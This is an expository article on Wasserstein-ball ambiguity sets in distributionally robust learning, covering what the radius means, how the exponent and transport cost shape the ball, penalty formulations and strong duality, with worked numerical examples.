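# Wasserstein ambiguity sets in distributionally robust learning: the meaning of the radius and the penalty-based alternatives

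## Robust learning and the Wasserstein distance

Distributionally robust learning trains a predictive model to perform well under every data distribution in a chosen set around the observed data, whereas ordinary training uses only the observed data. The set represents uncertainty about the source of the data and how that source may later change. A common choice is a ball in the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must be moved to turn one distribution into another. The radius of the ball sets how much change the model must withstand. Some methods instead penalize movement of the data at a fixed rate, and others set an acceptable loss without fixing the amount of change in advance.

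### Where average training loss fails

Let $z$ be a data point, for instance a patient's measurements together with a diagnosis, and let $\ell(\theta; z)$ be the loss that a model with parameters $\theta$ incurs on it. Ideally the trainer would minimise the expected loss $\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta; Z)]$ under the true distribution $P$. Nobody observes $P$. What the trainer has is $n$ examples $z_1, \dots, z_n$, and standard practice is to minimise their average loss,

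$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; z_i) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat P_n}[\ell(\theta; Z)],$$

where the empirical distribution $\hat P_n$ puts weight $1/n$ on each example.

Minimising the average training loss can go wrong even if the data distribution does not change. In *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015) describe the "optimizer's curse", in which a decision that is optimal for one dataset often performs worse than expected on a second dataset from the same distribution. For any fixed $\theta$, the average training loss is an unbiased estimate of the true loss, but minimisation selects the $\theta$ with the lowest average, which is low partly because that $\theta$ fits chance features of the sample. On average, the minimum training loss is therefore at or below the best achievable true loss, while the true loss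 of the chosen model is at or above it. In machine learning this effect is called overfitting, and it is worst when $n$ is small.

More data from the same source reduces overfitting but doesn't help when the source changes after training. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, trace such shifts to changes in the population and to faults in the pipeline that prepares a model's inputs. Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, tested a tumour classifier, without retraining it, on tissue images from five hospitals. Three hospitals shared a scanner and served as the reference; the other two each had their own scanner. At one of these two, the model's AUC (a score for ranking tumour images above normal ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance) fell by about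 0.25. At the other, it rose by 0.03 to 0.05. Yet the data from both hospitals were roughly 25 times as far from the reference data, in Wasserstein distance, as random batches of the reference data were. The damage depends on a shift's direction as well as its size, so robust learning considers the worst shift of a given size.

### The min-max problem

The formal version replaces the single distribution $\hat P_n$ by an ambiguity set $\mathcal{P}$, the set of distributions against which the model is to perform well:

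$$\min_{\theta} \; \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{P}} \; \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta; Z)].$$

For a fixed model, an imaginary adversary searches $\mathcal{P}$ for the distribution with the highest expected loss. The trainer then chooses the model with the lowest worst-case loss. (The formula has a supremum instead of a maximum because the adversary can sometimes approach the worst-case loss without reaching it.) If $\mathcal{P}$ contains the true distribution, the worst-case loss is an upper bound on the true loss.

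If $\mathcal{P}$ contains only $\hat P_n$, the min-max problem is ordinary training. At the other extreme, $\mathcal{P}$ contains every distribution on the data space. The adversary then puts all probability on the most harmful data point, and the trainer solves a classical robust optimisation problem that does not involve probabilities. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) presents the approach as a blend of these two traditions and traces it to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor who knows only the mean and variance of demand.

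Distributionally robust learning depends heavily on the choice of ambiguity set. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn want the set to be rich enough to contain the true distribution with high confidence, but small enough to exclude pathological distributions that would make the model needlessly cautious. Scarf's kind of set, which fixes a few moments such as the mean and variance, does poorly at excluding them because very different distributions can share the same moments. With a ball around the empirical distribution, the trainer can adjust the size and shrink it as data accumulate. Defining the ball requires a notion of distance between distributions.

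### Couplings and transport cost

Picture two distributions $P$ and $Q$ as two piles of sand of equal mass. A coupling $\pi$ is a plan for reshaping the first pile into the second: formally, a joint distribution of a pair $(Z, Z')$ in which $Z$ has distribution $P$ and $Z'$ has distribution $Q$. It says how much probability moves from where to where, and it may split the sand at one point between several destinations. Let $c(z, z')$ be the transport cost, the cost of moving one unit of probability from $z$ to $z'$. The optimal transport cost between the distributions is that of the cheapest plan,

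$$\mathrm{OT}_c(P, Q) = \inf_{\pi \in \Pi(P, Q)} \mathbb{E}_\pi[c(Z, Z')],$$

with $\Pi(P, Q)$ the set of all couplings. Usually $c$ is a power of a distance, $c(z, z') = d(z, z')^p$ with $p \ge 1$. The $p$-Wasserstein distance is then the $p$-th root of the optimal cost:

$$W_p(P, Q) = \Big( \inf_{\pi \in \Pi(P, Q)} \mathbb{E}_\pi[d(Z, Z')^p] \Big)^{1/p}.$$

Taking the $p$-th root gives $W_p$ the same units as the data and makes it a metric on distributions with a finite $p$-th moment. It is symmetric, is zero only when $P = Q$, and satisfies the triangle inequality.

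When both distributions are supported on finitely many points, finding the optimal transport plan is a linear program, the classical transportation problem, as Gao and Kleywegt (2016) point out in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*. With two points on each side, it can be solved by hand. Let $P$ put probability 1/2 each on the positions 0 cm and 2 cm, and let $Q$ put probability 1/2 each on 1 cm and 9 cm. If a plan moves mass $t$ from 0 cm to 1 cm, with $0 \le t \le 1/2$, the marginals determine the rest of the plan.

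| Move | Mass | Distance (cm) | Squared distance (cm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | $t$ | 1 | 1 |
| 0 to 9 | $1/2 - t$ | 9 | 81 |
| 2 to 1 | $1/2 - t$ | 1 | 1 |
| 2 to 9 | $t$ | 7 | 49 |

For $p = 1$ the total cost is $8t + 10(1/2 - t) = 5 - 2t$. It is smallest at $t = 1/2$, where all the mass at 0 goes to 1 and all the mass at 2 goes to 9, so $W_1(P, Q) = 4$ cm. For $p = 2$ the total cost is $50t + 82(1/2 - t) = 41 - 32t$. The same plan is optimal and has a total cost of 25 cm², so $W_2(P, Q) = 5$ cm. $W_2$ is larger because squaring gives extra weight to the 7 cm move.

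### The Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem

For $p = 1$ there is a second way to compute the distance, and it makes no mention of transport plans. The Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem equates $W_1(P, Q)$ with the largest difference between the averages of any one function under the two distributions, provided that the function never changes by more than one unit per unit of distance:

$$W_1(P, Q) = \sup_{\mathrm{Lip}(f) \le 1} \big\{ \mathbb{E}_Q[f(Z)] - \mathbb{E}_P[f(Z)] \big\}.$$

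Here $\mathrm{Lip}(f)$ is the Lipschitz constant of $f$, its largest rate of change per unit of distance.

For any coupling $\pi$ and any such $f$, the difference of averages equals $\mathbb{E}_\pi[f(Z') - f(Z)]$, which is at most $\mathbb{E}_\pi[d(Z, Z')]$. The difference therefore cannot exceed the minimum of $\mathbb{E}_\pi[d(Z, Z')]$ over all couplings. The harder half of the theorem is that the supremum over $f$ equals this minimum. Kuhn and colleagues explain it with a haulier who buys sand at each origin and sells it back at each destination. The owner of the sand accepts only if no price difference exceeds the cost of carrying the sand between the same two points, and under the best admissible prices the haulier earns exactly what the cheapest plan would have cost. In the example above, $f(z) = z$ attains the supremum. The mean of $P$ is 1 and the mean of $Q$ is 5, so no plan can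 move the mass an average distance of less than 4.

If the loss $\ell(\theta; \cdot)$ has Lipschitz constant $L$, then moving from $\hat P_n$ to any distribution within $W_1$-distance $\varepsilon$ raises the expected loss by at most $L\varepsilon$. We can therefore bound the increase without knowing in which direction the data have moved.

### Why not a Kullback–Leibler ball?

The best-known alternative measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

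$$\mathrm{KL}(Q, \hat P_n) = \mathbb{E}_Q\Big[\log \frac{dQ}{d\hat P_n}(Z)\Big],$$

the average under $Q$ of the log-ratio of the two probabilities. It is infinite whenever $Q$ gives positive probability to a region where $\hat P_n$ has none. A ball of any finite radius around $\hat P_n$ therefore contains only reweighted versions of the training set. Suppose now that the true distribution $P$ has a density, as is natural for continuous measurements. Then $P$ gives probability zero to the $n$ training points taken together, and $P$ lies outside the ball.

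Because the divergence is not symmetric, reversing its arguments gives a different ball. This ball, defined by $\mathrm{KL}(\hat P_n, Q)$, admits new data points, but it requires $Q$ to give positive probability to every training example, and a distribution with a density gives each of them zero. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn use this property to conclude that if $P$ has a density, a Kullback–Leibler ball around the empirical distribution contains it with probability 0, whatever the sample. The reversed ball is also odd in that the radius alone determines how much probability can go to a new region, however remote, as Gao and Kleywegt point out.

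A Wasserstein ball avoids this difficulty because spreading a point mass over its neighbourhood moves the mass only a short distance. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (Peyré, 2025) compares $n$ examples at the grid points $1/n, 2/n, \dots, 1$ with the uniform distribution on $[0, 1]$ to show that a grid can approach a density although the two never share any mass. Spreading each example evenly over the interval of length $1/n$ to its left turns the grid into the uniform distribution and moves the mass an average distance of $1/(2n)$. With 100 examples, a $W_1$-ball of radius 0.005 therefore contains the uniform distribution, whereas the Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite in both directions for every $n$. Real samples are less regular than a grid, so they need a larger radius.

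The difference matters even when all the distributions share the same finite set of values. Gao and Kleywegt compare histograms of grey levels, from 0 for black to 255 for white. A poor camera has washed out the contrast of a photograph, and the ball around the observed histogram should contain the true one. They also consider a third image, which is almost completely dark. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the observed histogram is 5.05 for the true image and 2.33 for the dark one, so any divergence ball that contains the true histogram also contains the dark one. The $W_1$ distance is 30.7 grey levels for the true image and 84.0 for the dark one, so a Wasserstein ball can contain the true histogram and exclude the dark one. The divergence compares probabilities only at the same grey level and does not reflect that level 100 is closer to 101 than to 200.

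Divergence balls are still useful. The worst-case loss over a divergence ball can exceed the true loss even if the ball doesn't contain the true distribution, and Kuhn and colleagues report results in which, for large samples, balls of the reversed kind give the least conservative confidence bounds on an expected loss. The case for the Wasserstein ball is strongest when the concern is data unlike any in the training set. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) similarly write in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* that divergences work well when the possible data points are fixed, while a Wasserstein ball also covers unseen ones.

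### Radius, budget and penalty

The size of the ball can refer to either of two numbers. From here on, the radius $\varepsilon$ bounds the Wasserstein distance and carries the units of the data, while the budget $\rho$ bounds the average transport cost. For the cost $d^p$ they describe the same ball when

$$\rho = \varepsilon^p.$$

In the worked example with $p = 2$, a ball around $P$ needs a radius of 5 cm, or equivalently a budget of 25 cm², to reach $Q$.

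Papers call both quantities "the radius", so readers have to check which one is meant. For example, *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning* (Blanchet, Kang and Murthy, 2016) shows that the square-root lasso, a standard form of penalised linear regression, solves a min-max problem over a ball whose "radius" $\delta$ bounds a squared-distance cost. The penalty coefficient is $\sqrt{\delta}$. In the present notation, $\delta$ is the budget and $\sqrt{\delta}$ is the radius.

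| Work | Symbol | What it bounds | Present notation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn | $\varepsilon$ | $W_1$ | $\varepsilon$, equal to $\rho$ because $p = 1$ |
| Gao and Kleywegt | $\theta$ | $W_p$ | $\varepsilon$ |
| Peyré | $\rho$ | $W_p$ | $\varepsilon$ |
| Blanchet and colleagues | $\delta$ | Squared-distance cost | $\rho$ |
| Sinha and colleagues | $\rho$ | Transport cost, usually a squared distance, under the name "Wasserstein distance" | $\rho$ |
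| Kuhn and colleagues | $r$ | Transport cost in one definition, $W_p$ in the next | $\rho$ or $\varepsilon$ |

When the transport cost is squared distance, it is easy to confuse a bound on $W_2$ with a bound on the cost, $W_2^2$. A radius of 0.1 allows a root-mean-square displacement of up to 0.1 in the first case and about 0.32 in the second.

With these conventions the fixed-radius problem is

$$\min_\theta \; \sup_{Q:\, W_p(Q, \hat P_n) \le \varepsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta; Z)],$$

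and the fixed-penalty problem, which has no ball and charges a price $\gamma$ per unit of transport cost, is

$$\min_\theta \; \sup_{Q} \; \big\{ \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta; Z)] - \gamma\, W_p(Q, \hat P_n)^p \big\}.$$

The user sets a limit on how far the data may move in the first problem and a penalty on movement in the second. With a penalty, how far the adversary actually moves the data depends on the model and the data. Sinha and colleagues used the second problem because the first is intractable for deep networks with an arbitrary limit. A duality formula links the two, but Peyré cautions that for an arbitrary fixed penalty they "are not the same problem".

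## What the radius measures

### A budget for average displacement

The radius limits how far the data move on average, and the adversary decides how to divide that movement among the examples. A transport plan from the empirical distribution amounts to one distribution $Q_i$ per example, which describes where the mass at $z_i$ goes. A distribution $Q$ lies in the ball if it is the average of some $Q_1, \dots, Q_n$ with

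$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{Q_i}\big[d(z_i, Z)^p\big] \le \varepsilon^p.$$

This constraint does not limit how far any single example can move. With $p = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 1,000 examples, the adversary can move the examples a total distance of 100. It can move every example by 0.1, 100 examples by 1 each, or one example by 100. It can also split an example and move a small part of its weight much farther.

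Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn use an example in which all the data sit at 0. The adversary leaves most of the mass there and moves a share $m$ to a point at distance $D$, which gives the two-point distribution

$$Q_D = (1 - m)\,\delta_0 + m\,\delta_D,$$

where $\delta_x$ puts all its probability on $x$. Only one plan turns $\delta_0$ into $Q_D$, so $W_p(Q_D, \delta_0) = m^{1/p} D$. The largest share that can travel a distance $D \ge \varepsilon$ is therefore $m = (\varepsilon/D)^p$. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn consider only $p = 1$, but the same calculation works for every finite $p$. For $p = \infty$, explained below, no mass may travel farther than $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the shares are as follows.

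| Distance travelled | $p = 1$ | $p = 2$ | $p = \infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 50% | 25% | none |
| 1 | 10% | 1% | none |
| 10 | 1% | 0.01% | none |

In a dataset of 1,000 examples, 1% is ten whole examples, while 0.01% is a tenth of the weight of one.

The formula also gives an upper limit when the data don't all sit at one point, since by Markov's inequality the share of mass that travels at least $D$ is at most $(\varepsilon/D)^p$. *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees* (2026) uses a similar ratio. It estimates the regions that a dynamical system's trajectories will occupy, and the estimate is robust to displacements of the sampled trajectories up to a fixed distance. If the distribution of trajectories then shifts within a $W_1$-ball, the guarantee gains a term that depends on the Wasserstein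 radius divided by that distance. By the Markov bound with $p = 1$, this ratio limits the share of trajectories that can move farther than the estimate tolerates.

### How the exponent changes the ball

Raising $p$ at a fixed radius shrinks the ball. Kuhn and colleagues prove that $W_p \le W_q$ whenever $p \le q$. For $p = 1$ and $q = 2$, this holds because a mean displacement never exceeds the root-mean-square displacement. A $W_2$-ball of radius $\varepsilon$ therefore lies inside the $W_1$-ball of radius $\varepsilon$, and the $W_\infty$-ball lies inside both. In the earlier example with mass at 0 and 2 cm moving to 1 and 9 cm, $W_1$ was 4 cm and $W_2$ was 5 cm. The longest move in the best plan is 7 cm, so $W_\infty$ is 7 cm. A ball of radius 4.5 cm around the starting distribution contains the target distribution for $p = 1$ but not for $p = 2$ or $p = \infty$.

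This nesting holds for equal radii but can fail for equal budgets. A budget of $\rho = 0.01$ corresponds to a radius of 0.01 for $p = 1$ and 0.1 for $p = 2$. Uniformly shifting all the data by 0.05 then gives a distribution that is inside the $p = 2$ ball but outside the $p = 1$ ball.

If no two data points are more than $B$ apart, a bound in Peyré's book implies that $W_2 \le \sqrt{B \, W_1}$. For $B = 10$ and a $W_1$-radius of 0.1, the $W_2$ distance can be as large as 1, and the two-point distribution with 1% of its mass at distance 10 attains this bound. A $W_2$-ball therefore needs ten times the radius to contain the $W_1$-ball. If the data space is unbounded, no finite $W_2$-radius is enough.

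### Adversarial training as a special case

As $p$ grows, the longest moves dominate the average. In the limit only the longest move counts, and the amount of mass that makes it no longer matters. $W_\infty(P, Q)$ is accordingly the smallest distance $r$ such that some plan turns $P$ into $Q$ without moving any mass farther than $r$. Each example now has its own limit, and the adversary gains nothing by keeping other examples still. Under mild conditions on the loss and the data space, Peyré shows that

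$$\sup_{Q:\, W_\infty(Q, \hat P_n) \le \varepsilon} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta; Z)] = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \sup_{z:\, d(z, z_i) \le \varepsilon} \ell(\theta; z).$$

Minimising the right-hand side is standard adversarial training, which perturbs each training example within a distance $\varepsilon$ to maximise its loss and then trains the model on the perturbed examples. *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (2023) also identifies this minimisation with adversarial training, for image classifiers with labels held fixed.

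That paper notes that an attack with the same radius is strictly stronger for finite $p$. The adversary can move examples that are hard to misclassify less and move others further. Suppose that 100 examples all lie 0.5 from a classifier's decision boundary, that $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and that a point on the boundary counts as an error. An adversary who may move each example by at most 0.1 causes no errors. For $p = 1$, the distances moved may total 10, which is enough to bring 20 examples to the boundary. For $p = 2$, the squared distances may total 1 and each example requires 0.25, so the adversary causes four errors. If the distances to the boundary vary, the adversary starts with the nearest examples; Gao and Kleywegt note that a greedy procedure solves such problems.

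A model's accuracy under pointwise attacks of size 0.1 therefore doesn't guarantee the same accuracy over a $W_1$- or $W_2$-ball of radius 0.1. The converse holds because the distributions those attacks produce lie inside both balls.

### Worst cases for $p = 1$ and $p = 2$

*Comparative Analysis of Two-Stage Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Byeon, 2025) compares the distributions that the adversary chooses for the two exponents, in a planning problem rather than a machine learning one. A planner makes a decision, observes an uncertain quantity such as demand, and then pays for the best available correction. The loss is the cost of that correction, and its Lipschitz constant $L$ is the same for every initial decision.

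Byeon shows that when $p = 1$ and the uncertain quantity can take any real value, the worst-case expected loss is the average loss on the sample plus $\varepsilon L$. This extra term is the same for every decision, so the planner minimizes the average loss on the sample whatever the radius. The adversary can attain or approach the worst case by disturbing only one sample point. In some cases, it moves all of that point's weight a distance $n\varepsilon$. In others, no distribution attains the worst case, and the adversary approaches it by moving an ever smaller share of the weight ever farther away.

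For $p = 2$, this strategy of long moves fails because the transport cost grows with the square of the distance while the loss grows only linearly. The worst-case distribution exists, and it moves sample points by finite distances. The radius determines the Lagrange multiplier on the transport constraint, and the distances shrink as that multiplier increases.

Byeon's newsvendor example shows the effect on a decision. The newsvendor buys papers at price $b$, sells them at price $s$, and has observed demand on one day only. For $p = 1$ the best order equals the observed demand at every finite radius. For $p = 2$ it is

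$$\max\Big\{0,\; \text{observed demand} - \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\sqrt{\frac{s}{s - b}}\Big\}.$$

At a selling price of 5 and a purchase price of 4.5, each unit of radius lowers the order by about 1.6 papers. Caution is sensible with such a thin margin, since a newsvendor who knew the distribution of demand would order only its 10% quantile. In Byeon's simulations, the average order for $p = 2$ matched this optimum at one of the radii. However, the example allows negative demand, which Byeon interprets as customers selling papers to the newsvendor, and the adversary for $p = 1$ relies on this.

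Byeon also tested three facility-location problems, with five sample points and 20 runs per radius. The median cost on new data was at least as low for $p = 2$ as for $p = 1$ at every radius tested. Equal radii are a weak basis for comparison, though, because they describe different sets, and Byeon measured distance with the 1-norm for one and the Euclidean norm for the other. A more useful finding is that the decision changed gradually with the radius for $p = 2$, which leaves more room for error in choosing the radius. For $p = 1$, the decision first matched the one without robustness, then changed over a narrow range of radii to the one that guards against the single worst outcome.

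In learning, the Lipschitz constant of a model's loss usually depends on $\theta$, so for $p = 1$ the term $\varepsilon L$ does affect training by penalising models whose loss is steep. But the worst case may still depend on a tiny amount of mass at an implausibly remote point.

### The cost gives the number its meaning

We can interpret a radius of 0.1 only if we know the transport cost. Suppose a patient record contains height and age, and the cost of moving one record to another is the Euclidean distance between them. If every record shifts by the same amount in the same direction, and in one feature only, the radius allows the following shifts.

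| Unit of height | Radius | Largest shift in height | Largest shift in age |
|---|---|---|---|
| metres | 0.1 | 10 cm | 0.1 years |
| centimetres | 0.1 | 0.1 cm | 0.1 years |
| centimetres | 10 | 10 cm | 10 years |

Switching from metres to centimetres multiplies the distance assigned to a change in height by a hundred. Raising the radius from 0.1 to 10 restores the original allowance for height but also lets ages shift by a decade. No single radius recovers the original ball, because the change of units has altered its shape.

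A common remedy is to divide each feature by its standard deviation, so that the radius is measured in standard deviations. This is still a modelling choice, because it gives a shift of one standard deviation in age the same transport cost as one in blood pressure, even if ages are reliable and the blood-pressure monitor is not. A trainer who knows this can give age a higher weight, or an infinite weight to rule out changes in age. The transport cost need not be symmetric either, since Gao and Kleywegt remark that many of their results hold without symmetry. For a sensor that tends to read too low, the cost could therefore be lower for downward errors than for upward ones.

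The choice of norm matters most when there are many features. A 28-by-28-pixel image has 784 features, one per pixel. If every pixel changes by 0.1, the image moves by 0.1 in the maximum norm, by 2.8 in the Euclidean norm and by 78.4 in the 1-norm. A Euclidean radius of 0.1 allows each pixel to change by less than 0.004 if the change is spread evenly.

The other extreme is a transport cost that ignores distance and equals 1 for any change. Kuhn and colleagues show that the optimal transport cost is then the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. A radius of 0.1 lets the adversary move any 10% of the mass anywhere.

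Classification data also have labels, and the cost must say what it takes to change one. A standard choice for a data point with features $x$ and label $y$ is

$$c\big((x, y), (x', y')\big) = \lVert x - x' \rVert + \kappa \, \mathbf{1}\{y \ne y'\},$$

where the last term adds a price $\kappa$ if the labels differ. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Multiclass Support Vector Machine* (2024) interprets $\kappa$ as the distance between two examples with the same features and different labels. *Private and Distributionally Robust Federated Multiclass Classification* (2026) uses the same cost.

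For $p = 1$ the budget has to cover both kinds of change:

$$\text{average movement of features} + \kappa \times \text{share of labels flipped} \le \varepsilon.$$

The adversary can therefore flip at most a share $\varepsilon/\kappa$ of the labels. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\kappa = 1$ that is 10%, and flipping 4% lets the features move by at most 0.06 on average. A trainer who expects at most 2% of the labels to be wrong could set $\kappa = 5$. If the trainer later doubles the radius to allow for larger changes in the features, the limit on label flips also doubles unless $\kappa$ is doubled too.

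At $\kappa = 0$, the adversary can change labels even at radius zero. At $\kappa = \infty$, every distribution in the ball comes from moving the features alone, as *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) explains. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) also uses a cost that rules out label changes. This suits attacks that alter images but not labels, though it doesn't ensure that the labels remain correct. If an adversary moves an image of a 3 far enough, it looks like an 8 but is still labeled 3. For $p = \infty$, if two examples with different labels lie within $2\varepsilon$ of each other, the adversary can move both to the midpoint, where no classifier can label both correctly.

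### From distance to loss

For a loss with Lipschitz constant $L$, the Kantorovich–Rubinstein bound limits the rise in expected loss to $L\varepsilon$ for every $p$, because the $W_1$-ball contains every $W_p$-ball of the same radius. If the loss changes by at most 2 per unit of distance and the radius is 0.1, a model with an average training loss of 0.5 has a worst-case expected loss of at most 0.7. Peyré notes that the rise may be smaller than the bound for a particular loss, for instance one that is steep only far from the data.

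The Lipschitz constant $L$ depends on the same distance as the radius $\varepsilon$. The linear score $3x_1 + 4x_2$ changes by up to 5 per unit of Euclidean distance, 7 per unit of the maximum norm and 4 per unit of the 1-norm. If a change of units multiplies all distances by 100, $L$ is divided by 100, and $L\varepsilon$ stays the same once the radius is converted too. The product is in units of loss, which makes it easier to interpret than the radius alone.

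Some losses have no finite Lipschitz constant. Classification error jumps from 0 to 1 at the decision boundary, and a jump can make a tiny radius severe. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn give an example with all the data at 0 and a loss that is 0 there and 1 at every other point. Moving the data by any positive amount raises the expected loss from 0 to 1, so the worst case doesn't approach the true loss as the radius shrinks. Gao and Kleywegt extend the Lipschitz bound to losses that satisfy

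$$|\ell(\theta; z) - \ell(\theta; z')| \le L\, d(z, z')^p + M.$$

The expected loss then changes by at most $L\varepsilon^p + M$ over the ball. The constant $M$, which allows for jumps in the loss, does not shrink with the radius.

Losses that grow too fast cause a different failure. Take the squared loss $\ell(z) = z^2$ on the real line, again with all the data at 0. For $p = 1$ the adversary can move a share $\varepsilon/D$ of the mass to $D$, which gives an expected loss of

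$$\frac{\varepsilon}{D} \cdot D^2 = \varepsilon D.$$

For $p = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the expected loss $\varepsilon D$ is 1 when $D = 10$ and 100 when $D = 1000$. It grows without limit as $D$ increases, so the worst-case loss is infinite at every positive radius, as Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn point out. For $p = 2$, the largest share of the mass that can reach $D$ is $(\varepsilon/D)^2$, so the expected loss is $\varepsilon^2 = 0.01$ for every $D$.

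Gao and Kleywegt turn this into a general condition. They define the growth rate of the loss as

$$\limsup_{d(z, z_0) \to \infty} \frac{\ell(\theta; z) - \ell(\theta; z_0)}{d(z, z_0)^p}$$

for a fixed reference point $z_0$, whose choice makes no difference. If the growth rate is infinite, so is the worst-case loss at every positive radius. The exponent $p$ must therefore be large enough for the cost to keep up with the loss. The logistic loss of a linear classifier grows linearly, so $p = 1$ is enough. Squared prediction error needs $p = 2$, which fits the squared-distance cost that Blanchet and colleagues use for the square-root lasso. An exponential loss outgrows every power of the distance.

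On a bounded data space, the worst-case squared loss is finite, but the bounds can affect it as much as the radius does. If the data in the example must lie between $-B$ and $B$, the worst-case loss is $\varepsilon B$ for $p = 1$ and $B \ge \varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, raising $B$ from 10 to 100 increases the worst-case loss from 1 to 10.

### Sampling error and shift

The radius can serve two different purposes. One is to cover sampling error, the gap between the examples and the distribution that produced them. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn choose the radius so that the ball contains the true distribution with a given confidence. This radius tends to zero as the number of examples grows, at a rate that depends on the dimension of the data. It is needed even when the source of the data is stable, because the mass at each example has to spread out to fill the gaps between examples.

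The radius's other use is to cover a change in the data source or an attack. Peyré lists perturbed features and shifts between domains among what a radius can represent. In *Bigger Is Safer* (2026), a study of models that learn tasks from examples in their input, the ball surrounds a distribution of tasks and the radius is the strength of an adversarial shift. *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* similarly treats the radius as an attack budget. More training data do not reduce such a radius, because they contain no information about how a new scanner will change the data or what an attacker will do.

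Where both concerns apply, the triangle inequality lets us add the radii. If the empirical distribution is within $\varepsilon_{\text{sample}}$ of the true distribution, and the deployment distribution is within $\varepsilon_{\text{shift}}$ of the true one, then

$$W_p(\hat P_n, P_{\text{deploy}}) \le \varepsilon_{\text{sample}} + \varepsilon_{\text{shift}}.$$

Suppose that covering sampling error takes a radius of 0.4 and covering distribution shift takes another 0.1, so the ball needs a radius of 0.5. If more data reduce the sampling part to 0.05, the total falls to 0.15, but more data cannot bring it below 0.1.

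Confusing the two purposes of the radius can leave a model with too little protection or make it perform worse than necessary. If the radius shrinks as the sample grows, it protects the model only on data from the same source as the training data. Keeping the radius fixed can also protect against changes in the source, but it generally prevents training from converging to the best model for the original source, even with unlimited data. That loss of performance has no benefit if the source is stable.

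### Can anyone interpret a radius?

One objection is that a distance between distributions is hard to translate into real-world terms. A hospital may be able to say that a new policy will reduce laboratory testing by a fifth, but it would struggle to say that next year's patients will be within a distance of 0.3 of this year's. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022) argues for describing shifts through named parameters, so that users can rule out unrealistic changes. In its example, a model with 75% accuracy on the original data falls to 16% under the worst shift when the probability of ordering a test can change almost freely. The paper then allows only shifts that affect all patients in a similar way and reduce testing by at most 20%, and the resulting worst case looks more plausible.

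The objection is weak when the data have one feature with a familiar unit. In Gao and Kleywegt's photograph example, a distance of 30.7 grey levels means that the best plan changes brightness by an average of 12% of the scale from black to white. Label flips are just as easy to interpret, since $\varepsilon/\kappa$ is a proportion of the dataset. But when the features are height and age, the radius has no clear meaning until someone decides how many years count as a centimetre.

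For images, looking at the worst cases can help a user choose the radius. *Regularization via Mass Transportation* (2017) trained a classifier on ten handwritten 3s and 8s and computed the worst-case images at six radii from 0 to 1, once with label changes not counting towards the radius and once with no label changes allowed. The images show what the model has to withstand at each radius. They become more distorted as the radius grows, and a user can reject a radius that makes the digits unrecognisable.

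A known shift is also fairly easy to convert into a radius. Suppose the share of patients who receive a test falls from 50% to 40% and nothing else changes. One patient in ten then has a different value of the feature "tested". If two patients who differ only in that feature are a distance $\kappa$ apart, the $W_1$ distance between the old and new distributions is $0.1\kappa$.

The objection holds for the reverse translation. A ball of radius $0.1\kappa$ contains the fall in testing, but it also contains every other shift within that radius. The adversary could withhold tests from the patients whose results the model needs most, or leave testing unchanged and alter a few blood values drastically. The pathology images from the five hospitals show the same difficulty in real data, since two shifts of about equal size had opposite effects on the classifier. Measuring a past shift can show whether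 a ball is large enough to include it, but not whether the worst distribution in the ball is realistic. In target-based models, the trainer specifies an acceptable loss instead of a radius, but still needs a transport cost to define what counts as a large shift.

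## How duality turns a radius into a multiplier

Even for a fixed model, computing the worst-case loss over a Wasserstein ball means searching through infinitely many distributions. Strong duality replaces that search with a minimisation over a single number, the multiplier $\lambda$, which penalises transport. The fixed-penalty problem also penalises transport, so the same theorem determines how closely the two problems match.

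### The theorem and its conditions

For a fixed model we can write $\ell(z)$ for the loss and treat the worst-case expected loss as a function of the budget:

$$V(\rho) = \sup_{Q:\, \mathrm{OT}_c(\hat P_n, Q) \le \rho} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(Z)].$$

Now suppose that the adversary has no budget limit but pays $\lambda$ per unit of transport cost. The most it can get from example $z_i$ is the robust surrogate loss

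$$\phi_\lambda(z_i) = \sup_{z} \big\{ \ell(z) - \lambda\, c(z_i, z) \big\},$$

which is never below $\ell(z_i)$ because staying put costs nothing. By the strong duality theorem, for every $\rho > 0$,

$$V(\rho) = \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \Big\{ \lambda \rho + \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi_\lambda(z_i) \Big\}.$$

For a $W_p$-ball of radius $\varepsilon$, set $\rho = \varepsilon^p$.

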